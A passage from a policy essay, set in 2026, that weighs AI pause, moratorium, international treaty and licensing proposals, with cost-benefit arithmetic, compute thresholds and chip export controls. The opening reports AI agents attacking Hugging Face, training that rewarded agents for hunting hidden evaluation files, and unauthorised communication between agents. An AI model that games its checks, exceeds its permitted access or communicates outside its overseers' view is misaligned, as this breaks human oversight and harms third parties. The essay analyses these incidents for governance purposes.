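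Companies other than OpenAI have had incidents too. Besides Anthropic's three breaches, a Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

### Misbehaving models or careless companies?

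Some people read this evidence as a failure of containment rather than a sign that AI is becoming uncontrollable. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn’t trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence" as a possible explanation for the year's hacks.

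Much of the evidence supports this. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It gave isolated agents access to the same server and set them tasks with no solution. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also claims that the monitoring in its commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, the company had the tools but wasn't using them where it needed them most. A security standard with regular inspections would address that at much lower cost than a moratorium.

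Better containment would have stopped the attack, but OpenAI's own review partly explains why the agents tried to get around explicit instructions. During a training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more common, and training then reinforced the behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI had accidentally trained its models to cheat and discovered both trends only when it looked back after the attack, which means it does not have good control over what it is building.

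METR's difficulties also show how hard it has become to check such systems. Its investigators could not have done the work in six days without analysis agents, but those agents produced well over a thousand pages, missed important evidence and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were assessing.

The claim that control lags behind capability therefore holds on either reading, but the remedy differs. Carelessness calls for better security and outside inspection, while a halt makes more sense if developers don't know how to train models that reliably stay within their instructions. The July evidence points to both problems, but it doesn't show how much of the danger would remain once the companies had fixed the carelessness, which is the easier of the two.

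### What a year or two could buy

Amodei made the best-known case for buying time in September 2026. He wrote that two developments had changed his mind about the pace of progress. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. Amodei fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thinks every frontier company should treat as if it had happened to them.

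His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier company takes in outside evaluators, who check its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
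- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not plan, deceive or carry out cyberattacks well enough to be worth studying for those behaviours. Studying them would have been like trying to understand human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". The models of 2026 can do these things, so researchers can now learn from them. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and they spent that time on alignment (making a model's aims and behaviour match what people intend). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his other uses for the time: more disciplined operations, longer testing, and interpretability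 (the study of what happens inside a model).

He does not estimate how much of the risk a year would remove. After July, OpenAI announced better isolation for its test environments, more monitoring of its models' reasoning and a central process for handling incidents. That is decent evidence that developers can use extra time to repair a fault they have already found. It is weaker evidence that researchers could meet a deadline for solving an open scientific problem, such as how to give a model aims that remain stable as it becomes far more capable.

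Chips would also keep improving during a pause, and researchers would keep having ideas, so the first developer to resume could make a sudden leap in capability and leave everyone less time to adapt. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by raising the permitted level of capability in steps, but such a moratorium would closely resemble pacing.

Amodei insists that pacing is not a halt. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He opposes a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe otherwise. His comparison with bacteria also suggests that researchers learn most from models that resemble the dangerous ones, and that a complete stop would leave them with only the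 present generation to study.

Others think slowing down is far too little. The Irreplaceable campaign wants all frontier development to stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established Californian nonprofit, wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers cannot choose a model's aims precisely, because they grow it through training instead of designing it part by part. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would be able to prevent anyone from correcting them, so developers would have to succeed the first time, using methods they had tested only on weaker systems.

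Amodei and MIRI disagree largely about whether lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. The events of July give some support to both. OpenAI compares its agents' cheating with that of a boat-racing program from a decade earlier, which learned to circle round collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. The fault is recognisably the same, which suggests that researchers can learn about future models by studying current ones. But nobody studying the boat program would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves and attack another company. Two years of research could be very valuable if strong models keep failing in familiar ways. MIRI has the better argument if the failures that matter appear only above some level of capability, because the extra time would then help rather little.

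### When is delay worth the cost?

Even a pause that lowers the risk could cost more than it saves. Let Δp be the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of delaying AI's benefits. A pause is worth having when

Δp × L > C.

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so the benefits and harms of a pause can both be measured in lives. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 20 million of those deaths annually, delaying it by two years would lead to 40 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. A two-year pause would therefore save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the probability of extinction by about half a percentage point (40 million divided by 8.2 billion).

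The two sets of assumptions below are illustrative, though the sceptical estimate of the overall risk is close to the superforecasters' median.

| | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without a pause | 10% | 0.4% |
| Share of that risk removed by a two-year pause | One fifth | One tenth |
| Reduction in probability | 2 percentage points | 0.04 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved | 164 million | 3.3 million |
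| Lives lost through delay | 40 million | 40 million |

The pause saves about four times as many lives as it loses under the worried assumptions, but loses about twelve times as many as it saves under the sceptical ones. Even if it removed the sceptics' entire 0.4% risk, it would save only 33 million lives in expectation, fewer than it would lose. At the tournament specialists' median risk of 3%, the pause would need to remove about a sixth of the risk to save as many lives as it loses.

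The argument for a long, general halt depends just as much on the catastrophe being extinction or something close to it. If the worst plausible outcome killed 100 million people instead of everyone, a two-year pause would have to lower its probability by 40 percentage points to break even. Serious cyberattacks and economic damage, even in the hundreds of billions of dollars, could justify strict rules but are unlikely to justify giving up cures on this scale.

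Counting lives equally also omits two considerations that favour the pause. Disease mostly kills older people, whereas extinction would kill children too and prevent every later generation from being born. However, a badly designed pause could let less careful developers take the lead. Δp would then be negative, and there would be no benefit to weigh against the harm of delay.

Economists have studied the same trade-off with more structure. Charles Jones of Stanford University, in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but brings a constant annual risk of extinction. In his simplest model the society should stop when

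δ × v > g,

where δ is the annual risk, g is the growth rate with AI, and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones takes v to be about 6 in the United States today. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, another year of AI brings a gain worth 10% of consumption against an expected loss worth 6%, so the society carries on. At a risk of 2% the loss is 12%, and it should not start.

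People value life more highly relative to consumption as they grow richer, so v rises and the society eventually stops running the AI. When it stops depends on how quickly extra consumption comes to add less to wellbeing. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount to wellbeing, the society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes about 55 times richer and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. Under a common alternative assumption, in which the benefits of wealth level off, it stops after four and a half years, accepting a risk of about 4%.

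Jones also finds that a society should tolerate much more risk if AI lengthens lives as well as raising incomes, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption as people get more of each. This is a good reason to take seriously the harm of delaying the medical advances Amodei hopes for. But in Jones's basic model, waiting does not make AI any safer, so the model shows when to stop developing AI but not whether a temporary pause would be worthwhile.

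*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that raises productivity but might cause a disaster. Businesses that adopt it cannot always go back to the old technology. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the new technology is safe, so the best policy in the model is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a mistake would do more harm. Businesses that do not bear all of the damage adopt too early. Applying the same regulation to every sector helps, but generally does not produce the best outcome.

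The model supports caution in adopting AI more directly than it supports a halt to development. A government could exercise that caution by keeping AI out of power stations while letting companies continue to train better models. But controlling adoption is not enough if development is itself dangerous, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

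### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, would write the demand for a halt into law by pausing advanced AI development. Casar says it would also immediately halt dangerous capabilities, such as developing biochemical weapons or using AI in place of human researchers to create new AI. Their published summary does not define "advanced AI", although the cost of the pause depends heavily on the definition.

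Before the pause could end, the new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would need safety rules and a process for reviewing models. It would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown or carry out unauthorised cyberattacks.

These conditions concern institutions rather than scientific progress. An energetic administration could set up the department and write its rules within months, well before researchers had learned to control the models. A hostile or underfunded one might never finish, and the temporary pause would continue by default. Neither result fits an argument based on closing the gap between capability and control. The rules might require proof of control before approval, but then most of the protection would come from the approval process rather than the pause.

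The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Their original wording arguably covered products already on sale. The later release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", a more sensible boundary for a permanent ban. The release keeps a separate test for any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Regulators would find this much harder to apply because nobody can safely test for that capability directly.

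The penalties are severe enough to deter even a company that would treat a fine as a business expense. The "corporate death penalty" would permanently dissolve the company and cancel its charter. The prison terms, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, would give executives something personal to lose even where the damage would exceed everything their company owns. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built in defiance of the ban, if that were still possible. The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop anyone else from building one.

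The permanent ban needs a stronger justification than the pause. If people can't yet control superintelligence but might learn how in a few years, that is a reason to wait. A ban with no end date makes sense only if they will probably never learn, or if they should not build superintelligence even when they can control it. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but developers would have to persuade legislators to do so, whereas under the Future of Life Institute's 2025 wording they would have to persuade scientists and the public.

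## Could a moratorium be enforced, and would rivals keep to it?

Even a worthwhile moratorium could fail if developers evaded it or a rival country ignored it. Governments could at least look for the hardware. Ten thousand AI chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in just under four months, cost roughly $300 million at 2025 prices. With their servers and cooling, they draw about 14 megawatts, which exceeds the average demand of 10,000 American homes. Most such chips come from Taiwan, so inspectors could track new ones from a small number of factories.

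A few clever researchers with an idea are much harder to find than a data center. How well a moratorium could be enforced therefore depends largely on what those researchers could do without a data center.

### A draft treaty

MIRI, the nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt, has published one of the most detailed plans for enforcing one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would go well beyond the Sanders and Casar bill, which can bind only companies the United States can reach. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a similar moratorium, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

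MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Like SB 53, the draft uses training compute as a stand-in for the danger. The last column below shows how long 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would take to reach each limit at their theoretical top speed. Real training runs usually reach half that speed or less.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
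|---|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 operations | Free | Up to a week |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| New model, above 10^24 | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 | Banned | More than ten weeks |

Scher and colleagues' proposed ban on new models starts at a hundredth of the training compute threshold in California's SB 53. It would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. They set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better methods will let developers achieve more with the same compute. Exceptions could cover safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars.

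Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find every cluster in its territory larger than sixteen H100s and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Each government would list the chips by serial number, update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any of them. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

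A developer that wanted to train in the monitored range would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Two on-site inspectors, one representing the United States and one representing China, would check that the run used only techniques from an approved list, and both would have to approve it in writing. Each country could therefore block the other's runs, and two governments that suspect each other of theft would find that hard to accept.

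Under the draft treaty, countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Violators would face diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions, and if those failed, members could act to disrupt their project. The draft's main text is vague about that last step. MIRI's Yudkowsky has been blunter, writing that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

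Scher and colleagues defend the design by pointing to arms control. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a numerical limit like the one on compute. Inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. These cases show that rival states will accept intrusive inspection but, as the drafters concede, not that inspection would work for AI. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Most people consider that treaty a success anyway, but MIRI believes that one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so its treaty would have to work without a single failure.

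### What inspectors could miss

A cheat could split a training run among many small clusters and link them over the internet. The draft counts linked clusters as one, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to find it. Sixteen H100s can perform at most 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, so a run of 10^26 would occupy 200 such clusters for a full year at top speed, and probably more than 400 in practice. A company would struggle to hide that many sites from its own staff and electricity suppliers. A government could do it more easily, or could build one large data centre in secret. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them once they saw what superintelligence would mean for their power.

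Further training of existing models is easier to hide. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download many of them. Someone with 16 chips could reach the limit for further training in a few months without declaring anything. Users can also get better answers without any training by letting a model reason for longer. The treaty would stop large improvements to old models, but a patient group could still make small ones.

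Research on better methods needs even fewer chips. Scher and colleagues would ban research aimed at more capable general models, though they call such a ban controversial and normally a bad idea. Inspectors would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. This is more feasible because, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

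That estimate counts only people, but AI systems now do some of the research too, and inspectors cannot get reliable answers by interviewing a model about its loyalties. The drafters wrote that once a model can do a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. They thought their design would be sufficient "if implemented today", meaning November 2025. A year later, a treaty would probably have to cover what the leading companies do with the models they already own, which counting chips does not reveal.

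### How a fixed threshold decays

How long a fixed threshold stays useful depends on how fast training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in

log 10 / log r years.

Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 per year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024). That study estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 per year. The table shows how each rate would reduce the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

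| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needs only 10^25 after | Needs only 10^24 after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5.3 times | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

At the central estimate, developers could within months train a model as capable as one just over SB 53's threshold today without exceeding that threshold. In about four years, they could train one within MIRI's much lower limit. The study's data end in 2023, before AI systems did much AI research, so the faster rows deserve more attention than their place at the edge of the range suggests.

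Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A regulator who lowered the threshold every year could still find that one paper had made it obsolete within months.

Lowering the threshold also has a limit. Sixteen H100s running at top speed for a year fall short of 10^26 operations by a factor of 200. With a threefold gain each year, that shortfall would disappear in just under five years. A cluster too small for inspectors to notice could then produce a model like today's best. This is why Scher and colleagues insist on restricting research. Without that restriction, they expect home computers to become dangerous eventually, and they think monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

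A compute threshold alone can therefore support a pause of a year or two. A halt lasting decades, which MIRI thinks may be necessary, would need either a ban on much of AI research or a measure of danger that does not depend on compute.

### Would a pause end in a sudden jump?

Critics call the better chips and ideas that build up during a pause an "overhang". *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) made the best-known case that releasing this overhang would be dangerous. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued during a pause, better hardware alone would make AI systems run 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty.

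Hardware is the smaller part of the problem in a short pause. At Belrose's rate, it would improve by a factor of 1.7 in two years. If researchers also kept improving their methods at the threefold rate, the combined improvement would be nearly 16 times, as much as a decade of better chips alone. A pause that stops large training runs but not research would therefore build up an overhang much faster than a treaty that also limits research.

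Belrose objects that a pause would lead to sudden jumps in AI capability. Researchers make AI safe mainly by watching a model misbehave, correcting it and trying again, and a sudden jump leaves them less time to do this. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from a model with the wrong aims comes from such jumps. Even after a jump, AI would be no more capable on a given date than it would have been without a pause, since the same chips and ideas would have arrived anyway and companies would have been using them all along.

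Belrose accepts that lifting the limits in stages would help. But better hardware would still reach developers faster than without a pause, and it is optimistic to expect a careful timetable from governments under pressure to end the pause. By then the argument over lifting it might have become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research. Other critics worry instead that politicians, knowing a jump was coming, might keep extending the pause to avoid it, and each extension would make the eventual jump bigger.

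The objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023. Belrose assumed that without a pause, each model would be only modestly better than the one before. If AI is now speeding up its own development, as Amodei believes, such gradual progress may no longer be possible, and jumps could come with or without a pause. The objection still applies to a short, general halt that doesn't restrict research. It would give safety work an extra year or two, then release about 16 times as much effective computing power all at once.

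### China and the American lead

Opponents of a pause most often object that it would let China take the lead. Supporters partly accept this. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

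A lead limits how much developers can delay their own progress before rivals catch up. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and Chinese developers continue at full speed. If the Americans stop completely, the two are level after six months. If they slow to half speed, the gap takes a year to close, but they have still delayed their own progress by only six months. A six-month lead is therefore too short for the year or two of delay that Amodei wants.

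Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to extend the lead that a slowdown would use up. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that a key part of pacing is to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". He wants the United States to withhold advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Indian Express adds that he also wants better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which is training a model on a better model's answers. If Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would last longer than the simple calculation suggests.

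Nobody knows exactly how large the United States' lead over China is. Artificial Analysis, a company that scores models on a common set of tests, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in September 2026. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, then the leading open-weight model. That gap of about 12 points does not convert into months, and Chinese companies may have better unreleased models. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that Chinese models are often cheaper and, by some measures, just as capable. Alberto thinks China is so far behind that the West could slow down without losing its dominance. Such loose estimates are a poor basis for a unilateral pause of any length, because the United States might learn only afterwards that it had lost its lead.

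Falling behind matters most to people who expect AI to decide military power. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Someone who believes that has a strong reason to refuse a unilateral pause. The same belief would give each side a reason to want an agreed halt, since neither would gain on the other if both complied, but it would also tempt each side to cheat.

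#### How Beijing responded

China's government reacted badly to Amodei's September essay. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), said its true agenda was to curb Chinese AI.

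This is weak evidence about how China would answer an offer of a halt on equal terms, because Amodei had made no such offer. His essay asked Washington to deny China chips and to crack down on smuggling and Chinese access to data centres abroad, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* had accused Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country takes a step it regards as defensive, others see a threat and respond in kind, and everyone ends up less safe.

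Chinese officials worry about AI. The Korea Times reports a warning from Chen Yixin, a senior security official, that AI in hostile hands could threaten political and ideological security and vital computer systems. This fear of foreign powers with better AI might lead Beijing to accept talks about accidents, which the two governments agreed to in September, but it could just as well lead it to race. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. Amodei briefly floated a global pause in September but thought an agreement on one "unlikely".

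Belrose doubts that fear would ever be enough. Belrose considers the chemical weapons ban a poor precedent because chemical weapons are far less useful than advanced AI would be, and countries gave up little by banning them. Belrose sees a closer parallel in the atomic bomb, which the major powers developed as fast as they could. AI does offer much more than chemical weapons to anyone who defects, but Belrose's argument assumes that countries expect to control what they build. A government that came to share MIRI's fears would see no benefit in building it first.

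#### What chip controls have shown

American export controls are the closest thing to a trial of chip monitoring, and their record is mixed. Amodei calls them a major contributor to the American lead. But in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That is almost 90 times as many as in the ten-thousand-chip example, although many companies would have shared them. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China.

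Belrose, a critic of a pause, predicted that illegal developers would rent computing power in countries with looser rules. Chinese companies evaded chip restrictions in this way, by renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The Commerce Department did not issue a rule against this until 16 November 2026. A week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce agents had investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then passed to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

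Megaspeed was a major customer of Nvidia, so its chips were large and concentrated enough to find. Scher and colleagues rightly argue that governments can trace chips, but their case also depends on governments continuing to do so when the seller is one of the world's most valuable companies. Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, and Congress may attach the proposed Chip Security Act, among other measures, to its annual defence bill. Enforcing a treaty would also require knowing where chips are, and countries that cannot track them to protect their own lead are unlikely to do so for a shared halt.

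### Who would end it, and who would hold the power?

MIRI's draft sets no end date. It suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment research has a years-long record of success, experts agree the methods would work on superintelligence, and governments have strong controls against misuse. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that the halt could last for decades.

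The draft's voting rules also favour a long halt. Its governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could change the limits only if both agreed. Either could therefore keep the halt in place after the other considered it safe to resume. A country that wanted to resume could leave, but the others would have strong reason to suspect its motives. But as countries outside the treaty caught up, members would face growing pressure to end the halt, whether or not anyone had solved the safety problem.

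Belrose's more basic objection is that even if governments could enforce a worldwide pause, the institutions needed to do it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. Much in MIRI's draft treaty adds to that worry. Governments would track researchers and control the largest stocks of AI chips. Anyone training above the limits without authorisation would also be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an honest mistake would look like an attempt to endanger humanity.

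Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research without becoming a tyranny. Their argument is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. If it is many decades away, the treaty would create new surveillance powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might never come.

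The draft would have two rival states inspect each other rather than create a world government, and neither state could easily use the treaty to dominate the other. Their residents would have much less protection. A Chinese or American researcher investigated for forbidden work could not count on the rival power for help, since its inspectors would also want the research stopped.

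## How would licensing or pre-release approval work?

A moratorium stops every developer above a limit, whatever precautions the developer takes. Licensing lets a developer carry on once it satisfies a regulator, or a body the regulator trusts, that it is careful enough or its model is safe enough. If most models are safe, licensing sacrifices far less than a moratorium. But it protects people only if someone can tell safe models from dangerous ones.

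The word "licensing" covers three permissions that a government could grant separately.

- A developer's licence allows a company to train or release frontier models at all, much as a banking licence allows it to take deposits.
- Model approval covers a single product. Aviation authorities do this when they certify a new type of aircraft.
- An evaluator's licence allows an outside organisation to carry out the tests or audits that the law demands.

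A company that loses its developer's licence has to stop all its frontier work, whereas one that fails to get a new model approved can keep selling its old ones. The Frontier Act is a licensing bill only in a much weaker sense, because it would license only evaluators, and an evaluator's licence does not directly restrict AI companies.

### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman made the idea famous at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, when Senator John Kennedy asked him what rules he would write. Altman suggested a new agency that would license any AI work above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He also wanted models tested for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves out of their developer's control, and audited by independent experts.

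Two months later, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues developed the idea further in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, others at universities and research institutes. They argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and capabilities spread quickly once someone steals or publishes a model. They wanted governments to set safety standards and require developers to register and report. Licensing was the strongest enforcement power they considered, and they thought only the riskiest activities would justify it.

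In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a licensing law. Companies would need a licence from an independent oversight body to build general-purpose models as sophisticated as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. Congress never enacted the proposal. States have also been wary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed by June 2026, while modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law.

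### From application to withdrawal

An approval system first needs a rule about who must apply. Most proposals combine a compute threshold with a test of the company's revenue or spending, to exempt universities and small firms. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer could not stay exempt by stopping just below the threshold and finishing the training afterwards.

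A developer applies for a licence once and renews it periodically, whereas model approval requires an application for each new model. Companies often change their models, so someone has to decide which changes require a new application. The Frontier Act leaves the criteria to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It gives adding a feature or publishing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as examples of changes that could require a new assessment.

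The next step is testing, which in Anthropic's framework focuses on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The developer would run its own tests and write a risk report. An outside evaluator would then read the unredacted report, examine the developer's most capable models, question its staff, and publish a review of whether the report's conclusions are sound.

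Thezvi supports such reports but doubts that a law could specify them well enough to make them hard for a determined company to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept another as its own policy. A regulator can partly guard against such gaming by inspecting the company as well as the model. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), explains why both are necessary. Model tests can reveal that a system became dangerous and the developer did nothing, while a company inspection can reveal that the developer never ran the tests.

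Opinions differ on who should do this work. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Fathom, which campaigns for the Frontier Act, favours private organisations. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology, but that competing verifiers could if they were answerable for real-world results. ARI thinks there is no healthy market of such verifiers yet. It wants government examiners to do all the work at first and to share it with private organisations only in fields where enough of them have proved competent. Even then, only government staff would judge whether a company's safety plan was adequate.

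The Frontier Act is meant to keep private verifiers honest by putting their licences at risk. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had assessed turned out to fall short of the standard. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer then ignored. This would give verifiers a strong reason to document problems, though companies would still choose and pay them.

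#### What counts as safe enough

The Frontier Act's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Suppose verifiers expected a model to save 10,000 lives through better medicine but gave it a 1% chance of causing 500,000 deaths. The expected loss would be 5,000 lives, so the model could pass.

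Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but a drug usually endangers the same patients it might cure, while an AI model may endanger people who have never used it. Assessing a model also involves estimating the probability of events that have never happened, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Anthropic's test is whether a significant risk of catastrophe remains once the developer's safeguards are in place, regardless of any benefits. ARI would have a regulator write minimum standards and raise them over time, without ever letting the public's margin of safety shrink. If the regulator knew what to require, developers would find such standards more predictable than a cost-benefit analysis.

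#### Refusal and recall

Under true model approval, a developer whose model fails must fix it and apply again, or appeal. Under the less strict Frontier Act, a verifier sends the developer and the under secretary a report with any corrections it recommends. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting the recommendations, although later regulations could make some corrections mandatory.

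Only the commerce secretary could then stop the model, and only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional emergency order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could cover training and internal use as well as release. It could last up to 45 days. The secretary could then issue a final order lasting 90 days, and renew it as often as new findings justified. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

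Courts could not normally review the provisional order until the final one replaced it. A developer with a four-month lead could lose more than a third of it before a judge looked at the evidence. ARI would let emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend them, which would protect a wrongly accused company much better. But its plan would require the government to produce substantial evidence very quickly, and OpenAI needed four days after Hugging Face's announcement just to connect the July attack with its own agents.

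A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, much as airlines stopped flying Boeing's 737 MAX when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded it in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a regulator would have to be much surer that it was safe before approving it.

### What happens if the government does nothing?

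The proposals differ most in what they allow when no official has made a decision.

| Proposal | Who tests | What decides | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A new federal department | Rules still to be written | The model stays off the market |
| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners at first | Minimum federal standards | Release, unless there is a dispute over a safeguard |
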